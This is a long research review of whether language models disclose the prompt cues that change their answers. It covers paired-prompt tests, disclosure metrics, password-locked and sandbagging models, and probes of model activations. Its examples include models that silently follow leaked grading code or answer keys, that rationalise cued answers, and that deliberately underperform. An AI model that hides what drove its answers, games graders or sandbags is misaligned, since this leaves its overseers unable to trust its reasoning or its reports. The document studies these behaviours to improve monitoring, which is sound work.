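# Whether language models cannot or do not disclose the cues that influence them: evidence from prompting and fine-tuning

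## Cues that change answers and go unmentioned

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, each based on all the text before it. Before answering a hard question, most current models write out some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. This tends to improve the answer. It also lets people, such as a programmer or a safety team, read how the model supposedly reached its conclusion and object to a bad step.

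Inspection of this sort works only if the text includes whatever moved the answer, and often it doesn't. Put the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A)" in front of a multiple-choice question and many models will switch to A, then argue for A on its merits without a word about the professor. Such a remark is a cue: a piece of the prompt that points to an answer without being a good reason for it. (One might object that a professor's opinion is some evidence. But this professor has no name and offers no argument, and experimenters usually pick the letter at random.)

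A model may fail to mention a cue that changed its answer because it lacks the information it would need to report the cue's influence, or because it has the information and leaves it out. A better instruction or further training might get the model to disclose information it has, but if the information is missing, asking more insistently will produce guesses at best.

### One question, three prompts

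In an invented example, a model is asked in three separate conversations, "Which planet has the shortest day, (A) Saturn, (B) Jupiter, (C) Neptune or (D) Mars?"

| Prompt | Answer | Gist of the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | B | Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours |
| The question, with a professor who favours A | A | Saturn bulges at the equator more than any other planet, a sign of fast spin |
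| The question, with a professor who favours C | C | Neptune is smaller than the other giants, so it completes a turn sooner |

This is the paired-prompt test, and the model in the table shows cue use, meaning that the cue changes its answer. Models choose their words partly by chance, so a single switch from B to A could be luck, or the extra sentence could have disturbed the model in some way unrelated to its content. Both explanations are much less likely when the answer also moves to C after the third prompt moves the cue to C.

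Many experiments use only two prompts and guard against chance in other ways. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, draw the cue's letter at random from the options the model did not choose without the cue, and count a case only when the model switches to that letter. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, instead measure how often a model picks a particular wrong answer with the cue and subtract how often it picks that answer without it. This removes chance matches on average, but it cannot show which individual answers were due to the cue.

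None of the chains of thought in the table refers to the professor. If the one for Saturn had begun "The professor says A, but let me work it out", that would be a mention, since the cue appears in the text with no indication of its effect. A model discloses a cue only when it states that the cue influenced its answer, as in "I would have said Jupiter, but I am deferring to the professor". The disclosure rate is the share of cases of cue use in which the model makes such a statement. If the model would have chosen Saturn without the cue, the same statement is a false report.

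Besides opinions, experimenters have used cues such as an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, a claim that the model gave a certain answer last time, and a black square beside the correct option in every worked example. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) defines a cue as a continuous stretch of the prompt that might influence the model's behaviour and can be removed for comparison. One of its cues, an instruction that frames a morally ambiguous story in the first person, can shift the model's verdict in the user's favour.

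### What a silent model might be missing

To disclose a cue correctly, a model needs the cue's text, the fact that the cue changed its answer, and a way to put that fact into words. The text is rarely the problem, because it is in the prompt and the model has responded to it. But whether the cue changed the answer depends on how the model would have answered a prompt without it, and nothing in the model's context states that. Either the model's internal processing keeps a usable trace of the influence, or the model has to infer it from what it has learned about how models behave, as an outside observer would.

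*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemma-3-27B, when asked to explain a short program, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. The misleading names were visible in the original prompt, but only the second prompt showed that they had caused the error.

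Karvonen and colleagues then looked for such causal facts inside models, using tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into English descriptions. For a large set of behaviours like Gemma's, the tools' output almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But the English descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. This is weak evidence that models lack the causal fact because, as they point out, the relationship may be present in the activations and the tools may fail to detect it. The result does show how little we can conclude from finding the cue itself represented in a model.

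The third ingredient, the words, requires distinguishing a model's capacity to disclose from its propensity to do so. A model has the capacity if it can correctly report the influence under some suitable condition. Its propensity is how often it does so under ordinary conditions. The professor test measures propensity, so a low disclosure rate there doesn't establish that the model lacks the capacity.

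*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI evaluation in general. It treats a capability as a property of which more is always better for the task, and a propensity as a systematic tendency that can do harm when there is too much of it as well as too little. Disclosure fits the description of a propensity well, because a model that attributed every answer to the professor would never hide that influence, but its reports would be worthless.

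A chain of thought can omit a cue and still be accurate in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's computation runs in parallel across many parts of a network, so any prose account of it must leave things out, and that experimenters who label every omission "unfaithful" confuse an incomplete report with a wrong one. This is a fair objection to the label, but the omitted cue may still be the one thing worth knowing for someone reading the reasoning. The term "disclosure" describes what the experimenters observe without settling that dispute.

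### From few-shot patterns to the models of 2026

The test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. In one set-up, as Chua and colleagues describe it, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on the new question without mentioning the pattern. In another set-up, the user suggested an answer.

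Chua and colleagues, who include Turpin, extended the work to nine kinds of cue on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Suggesting a wrong answer raised the rate at which the model chose it by 23 percentage points. They also read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, from GPT-3.5 and from versions they had trained further, and for most kinds of cue they found no acknowledgement. When the cue was a suggested answer, GPT-3.5 acknowledged it 4% of the time. Checking the logic of the other responses would not have reliably exposed the cue's influence. For example, when GPT-3.5 answered a question about oil spills without a cue, it reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but with a cue towards the other option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases them.

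Models trained to reason at length disclosed the cues more often, but still less than half the time. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their headline disclosure rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 4 that the model used the cues much less than earlier models had, and in some settings essentially not at all. By that autumn the company considered the test unworkable on its recent models, but that conclusion was too strong. A 2026 replication tested ten Claude models and twenty others with the same six cues, on questions from MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All thirty models still followed cues. The newer Claude models did so less than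 the older ones, and less when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong opinion, but it followed a black square beside a wrong option on 24% of the eligible questions, and what looked like leaked grading code influenced it more than any other cue.

All thirty models also disclosed more often when the cue they followed was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may be an artefact. A correct cue counts only on questions that the model first got wrong, and on a second try the model sometimes finds the right answer by itself, with no influence to disclose. The experimenters therefore asked each such question several times without a cue and dropped the roughly 41% that the model solved at least once. The gap shrank to a median of 19 points but remained in all thirty models. Most models have few correct-cue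 questions left, so the size of the gap is uncertain for any one of them, but its consistency across models is hard to dismiss.

A model that discloses a professor's influence when the professor is wrong evidently has the words to do so, so a lack of words cannot explain its silence when the professor is right. But the model might notice the influence more easily when the professor is wrong, because its written reasoning often supports a different option from the one the professor suggests, and the model can read that conflict. When the professor is right, a sound argument for the suggested answer is available, so no such conflict appears.

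OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed cues fairly often, whereas the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did, though they were among the most likely of the thirty models to follow a wrong cue. OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for its newest models, so a disclosure could have been in the original text but left out of the summary. Summaries alone do not obviously explain the drop, since GPT-5's reasoning was also available only as a summary.

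### Twelve open-weight models, and who does the counting

Open-weight models usually show their full reasoning. Young ran twelve of them on 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. Averaged over the cues, the rate of switching to the suggested answer ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, and the resulting disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. A higher disclosure rate also does not guarantee fewer hidden influences. Qwen3.5-27B had a higher rate than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it used cues so much more often that it left more cases undisclosed, roughly 415 against 370 on the same questions.

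The kind of cue and the method of counting both made a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's classifications of 10,276 cases of cue use with those of a second method. The second method searches for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested", then passes cases without a match to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Cases | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
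|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor row shows the difference between mentioning a cue and disclosing its influence. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 found that only about half relied on the professor to reach the answer. In 883 cases the phrase search and panel counted a disclosure where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened twice. Over all five cues, the disclosure rate was 69.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4, 82.6% according to the phrase search and panel, and 74.4% according to the phrase search alone. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by one method and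 seventh by the other. These figures all describe the reasoning text, and models disclose less in the answers that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found words referring to the cue in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of a nearly identical set of cases.

DeepSeek-R1's measured disclosure rate was 39% in the 2025 study, 74.8% in Young's survey with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, and 94.8% with the phrase search and panel. Young's cues were blunter than the originals, which probably explains some of the difference. The choice of judge also explains some of it. In the thirty-model replication, using Claude Opus 4.8 as judge gave a much higher rate for R1 than the 2025 study had, while using the older Claude 3 Opus on the same transcripts gave a rate close to the original 39%.

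One of the transcripts on which those two judges disagreed was about an elderly patient who refuses insulin. R1 wrote a long argument for respecting the refusal and returned several times to grading code that favoured seeking a legal guardian. It wrote that it should not rely on the code and again concluded in favour of the patient's choice, but then answered that a guardian was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because the reasoning kept citing the code and the answer followed it, while Claude 3 Opus disagreed because the reasoning had argued against using the code.

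## Measuring a rise in disclosure and explaining it

Disagreements like the one over the insulin transcript matter less when the same judge counts disclosures before and after an intervention, because a lenient judge is lenient both times. The comparison can still mislead if training teaches the model a phrase that the judge happens to accept. Even with a perfect judge, a disclosure rate can triple without the model disclosing anything it previously left out.

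### The measures and a worked example

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat a chain of thought as a prediction. If it states that the cue decided the answer, a reader should expect a different answer when the cue points elsewhere. If it contains no such statement, the reader should expect the same answer. Running the other prompt shows whether the reader would have been right, and sorting responses in this way yields six measures:

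- disclosure rate = disclosed cases of cue use ÷ all cases of cue use (statisticians call this recall)
- cue-use rate = cases of cue use ÷ all responses
- hidden-use share = (1 − disclosure rate) × cue-use rate, which equals undisclosed cases ÷ all responses
- specificity = responses with neither cue use nor a false report ÷ all responses without cue use
- balanced accuracy = (disclosure rate + specificity) ÷ 2
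- geometric mean = √(disclosure rate × specificity)

Turpin and colleagues rely mainly on the hidden-use share because it counts the influences that a reader of the reasoning would miss. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, prefer the geometric mean. They avoid plain accuracy, the share of responses the reader predicts correctly, because it depends on how often the cues change answers. Their training cues changed the answers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 35% of MMLU questions, and the cues they kept for testing changed them on 16%. A reader who ignored the reasoning and always assumed no influence would be right 65% of the time with the training cues and 84% with the test cues.

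Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that each contain a cue. It uses the cue on 300 of them and discloses this on 60 of those, and it falsely reports using the cue on 2% of the other 700. The table compares this starting point with the results of three hypothetical interventions.

| | Start | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of cue use | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Disclosed | 60 | 180 | 60 | 270 |
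| False reports | 14 of 700 | 14 of 700 | 18 of 900 | 476 of 700 |
| Disclosure rate | 20% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Cue-use rate | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Hidden-use share | 24% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% | 98% | 32% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 79% | 79% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 44% | 77% | 77% | 54% |

When most people hear that disclosure went up, they have intervention (a) in mind, where the model follows the cue as often as before but discloses it on 120 more questions. In intervention (b), the model ignores the cue on 200 questions where it used to follow it without saying so. Its disclosure rate also rises from 20% to 60%, although the 60 disclosed cases are the same ones as at the start. Balanced accuracy and the geometric mean cannot distinguish (a) from (b). The hidden-use share can, but it rates (b) as better, which is reasonable if the aim is to reduce hidden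 influences and misleading if the aim is to learn what the model was able to report.

Intervention (c) has the highest disclosure rate and the lowest hidden-use share, but its reports are nearly useless. The model claims influence in 746 responses and is right in 270 of them, or 36%, which is only slightly above the 30% of all responses in which the cue was used. Balanced accuracy barely changes. The geometric mean rises more, from 44% to 54%, because it heavily penalises any model that seldom discloses. A model that decided at random, with even odds, whether to report influence would score 50% on both measures. Its geometric mean would therefore be higher than that of the starting model, whose few reports were mostly correct (60 of 74). A gain from a very low geometric mean should therefore be interpreted alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

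Both kinds of distortion occur in practice. Turpin and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with consistency training, Chua and colleagues' method of teaching a model to reason as if the cue were absent. On kinds of cue excluded from this training, cue use fell from 10% to 2.5% and the hidden-use share from 9% to 2.5%, but the disclosure rate also fell, from 8% to 4%. Turpin and colleagues' own method, fine-tuning on reasoning edited to admit the cue, raised the disclosure rate to 43% but left a hidden-use share of 6%. Judged by hidden-use share alone, the consistency-trained model therefore looked better, even though it was less open. When they then rewarded the more open model for following cues, it eventually reported influence almost every time, and its balanced accuracy fell from a peak of 77% to 57%. Specificity cannot be computed once a model follows the cue in every response.

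### Why the questions have to match

In (b), the model used the cue on 300 questions before the intervention. It disclosed the cue both before and after on 60 of them, left it undisclosed both times on 40, and stopped using it on 200. Disclosure therefore stayed at 60% on the 100 questions where the model used the cue both times. In (a), the model used the cue both times on all 300 questions, and disclosure rose from 20% to 60%. The overall disclosure rates before and after the intervention cannot show this difference, however large the sample.

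New cases of cue use can also distort the disclosure rate. If an intervention makes the model follow the cue on 300 more questions and disclose it each time, the rate becomes 360 of 600, again 60%, even though the model still doesn't disclose the cue in any of the 240 cases where it originally failed to. This is quite possible when an instruction to talk about influences draws the model's attention to the professor.

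Matching has weaknesses. By chance alone, a cue that changes an answer in one run may not change it in the next. Running the model twice without the intervention shows how much of this variation to expect. The intervention also affects which questions end up in the matched set. If it removes cue use from most of them, the few left may be the ones where the influence was strongest and easiest to report. In that case, the number of questions that dropped out or joined is as informative as the disclosure rate on those that stayed.

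### Five explanations of the same gain

Suppose an intervention passes these checks and produces (a) on matched questions. The result still has several possible explanations. The most obvious is prior access, meaning that the model already held information about the influence in a form it could use in its reports, but left it out. The model may instead read the professor's remark in the prompt, see that its own answer agrees, and guess that the remark mattered. Training may have created a new link between the influence and the report. The intervention may also have changed how the model reaches its answers, so that it now weighs the professor's opinion in writing. An accurate report of the new process would then be weak evidence about the old one. Or the model may be naming every cue as an influence, including in cases the experimenter did not test, where the reports are false.

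| Explanation | Held-out cues | False reports | Cue use | Training needed | Outside model given the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior access | Disclosure rises, even for cues unlike the trained ones | Rare, even when the answer matches the cue by coincidence | Unchanged | Little | Less accurate than the model itself |
| Guessing from the prompt | Disclosure rises if the cue is easy to recognise | Common when the answer matches the cue by coincidence, otherwise rare | Unchanged | Little | About as accurate |
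| Newly taught link | Disclosure rises mainly for cues like the trained ones | Rare for trained cues, hard to predict for others | Unchanged | More, and more again for each new kind of cue | Catches up after the same training, unless the link runs through the model's internal processing |
| Changed way of answering | Disclosure rises where the new habit carries over | Rare | Often changes, or moves to other questions | Varies | About as accurate, since the new reasoning shows the influence |
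| Indiscriminate reporting | Disclosure rises for all of them | Common everywhere | Unchanged | Little | At least as accurate |

These are tendencies, and an actual gain may have several sources at once. Still, some of the columns discriminate much better than others.

False reports are a good test only if the experimenter looks for them on questions where guessing would produce them. Suppose that on 100 of the 700 questions without cue use, the model would have picked the professor's option anyway. A model that reports influence whenever its answer agrees with the professor will disclose all 300 real cases and make 100 false reports. Its specificity is 86% and its balanced accuracy is 93%, well above the 79% of intervention (a), although this rule uses no information about what caused the answers. The only questions that require distinguishing influence from coincidence are the 400 where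 the answer agrees with the professor, and on those its specificity is zero.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) distinguish responses that switch to the cued option from those that resist it and those that would have chosen it anyway. When they test whether someone can detect the cue's influence afterwards, they leave out the responses that resisted, because comparing the chosen letter with the cued one is enough to identify them. Many other experiments cue only wrong options, so few responses match the cue by coincidence. Llama 3.1 8B answers about 73% of MMLU questions correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose a given one about 9% of the time without any cue.

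The comparison with an outside model tests most directly whether the reports draw on anything beyond the visible text. Hase and Potts use a simple version as a baseline. Another model sees the question, the cue and the final answer, but not the reasoning, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. Comparing its performance with that of a second monitor that also sees the reasoning measures what the reasoning adds. To test for prior access, the outside model should see everything the first model saw when it made its report, including the reasoning. If it then judges the influence equally well, nothing in the reports requires private information. If it does worse, it may be a weaker model or may not know how the first model usually behaves, so the fairest comparison is with a model of similar ability trained on the same examples.

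Tests on held-out cues do not settle why disclosure rose. Turpin and colleagues trained on two kinds of cue, a black square beside an option and an earlier answer forced on the model, and then tested on others such as a professor's opinion and an answer in the metadata. They acknowledge that the two groups are fairly similar. Each of these cues marks out one option, and a model can learn to recognise that without any insight into its own processing. Transfer between such cues is therefore compatible with prior access, with guessing and with a broad taught link. Transfer to a cue that does not look like a hint would be harder to explain by guessing.

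### How much training counts as a little

If the model already had the information, a few examples should be enough to bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A latent ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training, so they ask how much usable information the model absorbs from the examples.

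The calculation uses the link between prediction and compression. Before training on each example, the experimenter records how surprising the correct response is to the model, measured in bits (the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model gave it). After training, the experimenter measures the average surprise on new examples. The excess description length is the sum of the differences:

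EDL = Σᵢ (surprise at example i just before training on it − average surprise at a new example after training)

If four training examples take 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and a new example takes 1 bit with the finished model, the excess is 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. Random labels give an expected excess of zero however long the training lasts, because nothing learned from them helps predict new cases.

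A single example can have a large effect if the model already has the right rule among a few candidates. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One demonstration shows the model which response is wanted without teaching it to add. Similarly, one demonstration of "I am deferring to the professor" might show a model that such remarks are welcome.

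*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Bringing out an existing ability often takes only a few bits from one example. Controlled experiments tied the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limits the number of trainable parameters instead of the number of examples. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

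Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn the format of a response quickly and its substance later, so a sharp early gain may be in format alone. A model trained to disclose cues could learn to write sentences that attribute its answer to a professor long before it learns when they are true. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, which for disclosure would be the judgement of whether the cue mattered. An experimenter could also attach the same admissions to training responses at random. If disclosure rises just as much, the original examples taught the model only how to word an admission.

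Another difficulty is that cue use is rare. A rule that saves one bit on 10% of responses saves only a tenth of a bit per response on average, so a low overall figure may reflect how seldom the skill matters. Guessing from the prompt is also easy to learn, since the human writing that models are trained on describes people who defer to experts. Fast learning is evidence that training did not build the link from nothing, but it does little to distinguish prior access from guessing.

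### Models with a lock

To measure how well training recovers an ability that a model has but does not show, researchers need models that they know have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a programming model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as bad as a 1-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the good performance without using the password.

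On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, repeated training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where these models answered with one letter and no reasoning, this took a few hundred examples. The experimenters suggest that a full solution is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. It is unclear whether disclosure is more like the long-answer tasks or MMLU, because an admission is a passage of prose, but its truth depends on a single yes-or-no fact.

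Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, in many cases even when each area had its own password. More surprisingly, training on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved correctness on two of the four main tasks. So a gain after training doesn't necessarily mean that the training examples contained the information behind it.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It recovered most of the performance in programming, but it largely failed in mathematics when the locked model imitated a partner so weak that the model almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce. Similarly, if a model never discloses a cue, there is no disclosure to reinforce.

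Unlocking these models may be easier than getting an ordinary model to disclose the cues that influence it. Locking a model by fine-tuning is a shallow change, and when Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. Their locked models had also practised the hidden skill whenever the password appeared, whereas an ordinary model may never have practised reporting what influenced it.

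Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the exercise as a contest between two teams. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.) One team prepared five models, two of them locked on certain tests, and the other had to find the locked ones without knowing the passwords. Training on one correct demonstration of the relevant test restored full performance in both locked models, although for one of them this was discovered only after the searching team had run out of time.

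The same training sometimes improved models that were not hiding any ability. One unlocked model gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and the searchers wrongly accused it of hiding ability as a result. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by copying the demonstrated moves. In one locked model, a single demonstration added about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, while the password added only 13, so most of the gain did not come from recovering ability that the lock had hidden. Part of the excess may have arisen because the searchers trained for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test. A disclosure experiment that picks its best prompt or training checkpoint in the same way will also exaggerate its gains.

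### What a failed attempt shows

The "suitable condition" under which a model may show a capacity must exclude prompts that provide the ability itself, a limit set out by Greenblatt and colleagues. A prompt may ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. For disclosure, the equivalent of the dictionary is a prompt that shows the model its answers with and without the cue, because any competent reader could report the influence from those answers.

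Within that limit, one success shows that a model has the capacity, but no number of failures can rule it out, because an untried prompt might work. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, several methods failed on models that certainly had the ability. Neither prompting nor training the models to stop refusing requests reliably unlocked them, though the training had worked on locked models in earlier studies. One of the two models was locked on a single test, and demonstrations from other tests barely improved its performance there. The other was locked on many tests, and a demonstration from one often restored performance on several others. If a model's silence about cues is similarly specific, training it to disclose the black-square cue might not make it disclose the professor cue, even though it could report both.

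A method's failure to increase disclosure can also be informative. If a method reliably restores disclosure in models trained to suppress it, but has no effect on an ordinary model across many kinds of cue, then lack of access becomes the more likely explanation for the ordinary model's failure to disclose. A single instruction that doesn't change the disclosure rate is much weaker evidence.

### Many small nudges

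*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the assumption made so far that there is a definite fact, "the professor changed my answer", which a model either holds or lacks. It argues that a cue biases many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step, and that each biased choice is plausible in itself. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and see it more as real reasoning with a slant than as a story made up to defend a decision already made.

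Small nudges can add up as a model reasons. Suppose a model makes eleven choices, each equally likely to favour A or B, and then gives the answer that most of them favour. It will answer A half the time. If the professor's remark raises the chance of favouring A to 60% at every choice, the model will answer A 75% of the time, though no single choice would look odd to a reader.

In that situation, even a perfectly informed model could not identify whether the professor's remark caused a particular answer. Assuming the remark never pushes an answer away from A, about 50 of every 75 A answers would have been A anyway, so the most accurate report is that the remark caused roughly one in three. An experiment that runs each prompt once will count some of these reports as correct and others as false by chance, which limits the score any model can reach.

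Macar and colleagues tested the account on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each MMLU question 100 times with a mention of a professor who favoured a wrong option and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the mention made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, pasted each fragment into a prompt that didn't mention the professor, and had the model complete it 100 times.

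The longer the fragment, the more often the model ended on the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint therefore influenced the answer through the text of the fragment, even after the hint itself was removed. The word "Wait", which this model tends to use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Zaman and Srivastava, who separate a hint's effect through the reasoning from its effect by other routes, give an example consistent with these findings. When the hint is present, the chain of thought skips glaciers and grasslands and reaches the hinted answer.

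Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. The kinds of sentence in its reasoning, such as one calling a candidate overqualified, statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man. That figure may be too high, because a regression on which sentences appear can attribute an effect to a sentence that only states the decision.

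The gradual increase is weaker evidence for nudging than it seems, because it could also occur if the model settled on the professor's answer at once and then wrote a case for it. That case would also persuade a model that never saw the professor's answer, and would persuade it more as the argument went on. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly reflect reasoning of this kind. They add that hints fail to change the answer in more than 80% of attempts. This is consistent with a mild bias, but equally consistent with a model that decides early only on questions where it is unsure.

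In at least one documented case, a model left out a single, definite step in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal processing showed that it worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments bear on whether this is rare. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. At the end of the reasoning, the probes predicted which option the hint had favoured with more than 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma. Accuracy was lower in Llama but still far above chance. It was high at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and high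 again near the end. A bias present only in the drift of the text would not obviously make accuracy rise again.

But the probes recovered the hint even from responses that had not followed it, so this result does not show that the activations also encode the hint's effect on the answer. Stronger evidence comes from probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained to pick out responses in which the hint had changed the answer. Before the model had written a word, these probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. At the end, where the task was to separate switched answers from answers that matched the hint by coincidence, they did better than GPT-5 nano. These models' activations therefore contain information about the hint's influence that at least one outside reader could not get from the text, and the claim that there was nothing to withhold looks too strong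 as a general account.

However, this does not establish prior access. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger reader might have closed the gap. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples and may combine scattered signals that the model never combines when it writes a report. The early predictions could also reflect uncertainty rather than a plan to follow the hint. A model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would predict many of the switches. Testing the probes on questions about which the model was equally unsure would show how much of their success depends on detecting uncertainty.

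## Instructions to report influences, and repeated sampling

Probing a model's activations requires access to its internals, but anyone who uses a model can change the prompt. The simplest way to try to raise disclosure is therefore to tell the model to report whatever influences it. An experimenter can also leave the prompt unchanged, run it many times and look for a disclosure in any of the resulting chains of thought. Both methods are easy to use and have produced large increases in measured disclosure, though it takes some work to determine what those increases represent.

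### Eleven models and three system prompts

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested eleven models in December 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered MMLU questions that contained a hint towards a wrong option. In the main experiment, the hint was either a metadata tag marking the option as verified or a remark that a user "who is usually correct" believed it was the right answer.

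Mehta varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. The plain version told the model to think step by step. The monitoring version added that researchers were monitoring and logging the reasoning, which should accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. The explicit version told the model to check the question for hints, suggested answers and metadata tags before answering, and to state what it observed and whether it would "follow or ignore" it.

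Under the plain prompt, models acknowledged the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 responses. When told about the monitoring, they did so in 21.8% of 1,911, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the explicit instruction, they acknowledged the hint in all 1,969 responses. Individual models' rates under the plain prompt ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, though Mehta obtained only 57 responses from Qwen across all three prompts.

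Stronger notices about monitoring did slightly better. In a follow-up with some of the models, the original notice gave 33.2%, a promise of higher ratings for transparent responses 37.3%, and a warning that hidden influences would be flagged 39.1%. Combining all the notices gave 39.5%, while announcing a review by a safety researcher gave only 30.5%. Mehta recommends the warning as a compromise that avoids the false reports caused by the explicit instruction. But with 220 responses for each wording, a gain of six points could easily be due to chance. Mehta also counted false reports only under the explicit instruction, so nobody knows how many the warning causes.

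Another follow-up tested the explicit instruction on seven kinds of hint, including a textbook's answer, the answer chosen by 87% of earlier respondents and a label reading "high confidence". Models acknowledged the hints 85% to 90% of the time, and Mehta warns that the earlier perfect score may not generalise. With the plain prompt, acknowledgement ranged from 36.4% for the confidence label to 71.8% for the textbook. Both hints from the main experiment scored at least 40%, about twice the original average. The choice of models may explain this difference, but the gain from the instruction depends heavily on which experiment is used as the baseline.

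### What the acknowledgement rate counts

These figures include every response, whether or not the model followed the hint, so they are not disclosure rates. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model chose "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the tag, but the tag had not changed the answer, so there was no influence to disclose.

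Most of the responses that did not acknowledge the hint were like this one. Mehta's totals include 3,008 such responses under the plain and monitoring prompts, of which 2,101 gave the correct answer and only 382 chose the hinted option. Another 811 responses under these prompts did acknowledge the hint, but the totals don't show how many of them also followed it. The share of hint-following responses that acknowledged the hint could therefore be anything from zero to 68%.

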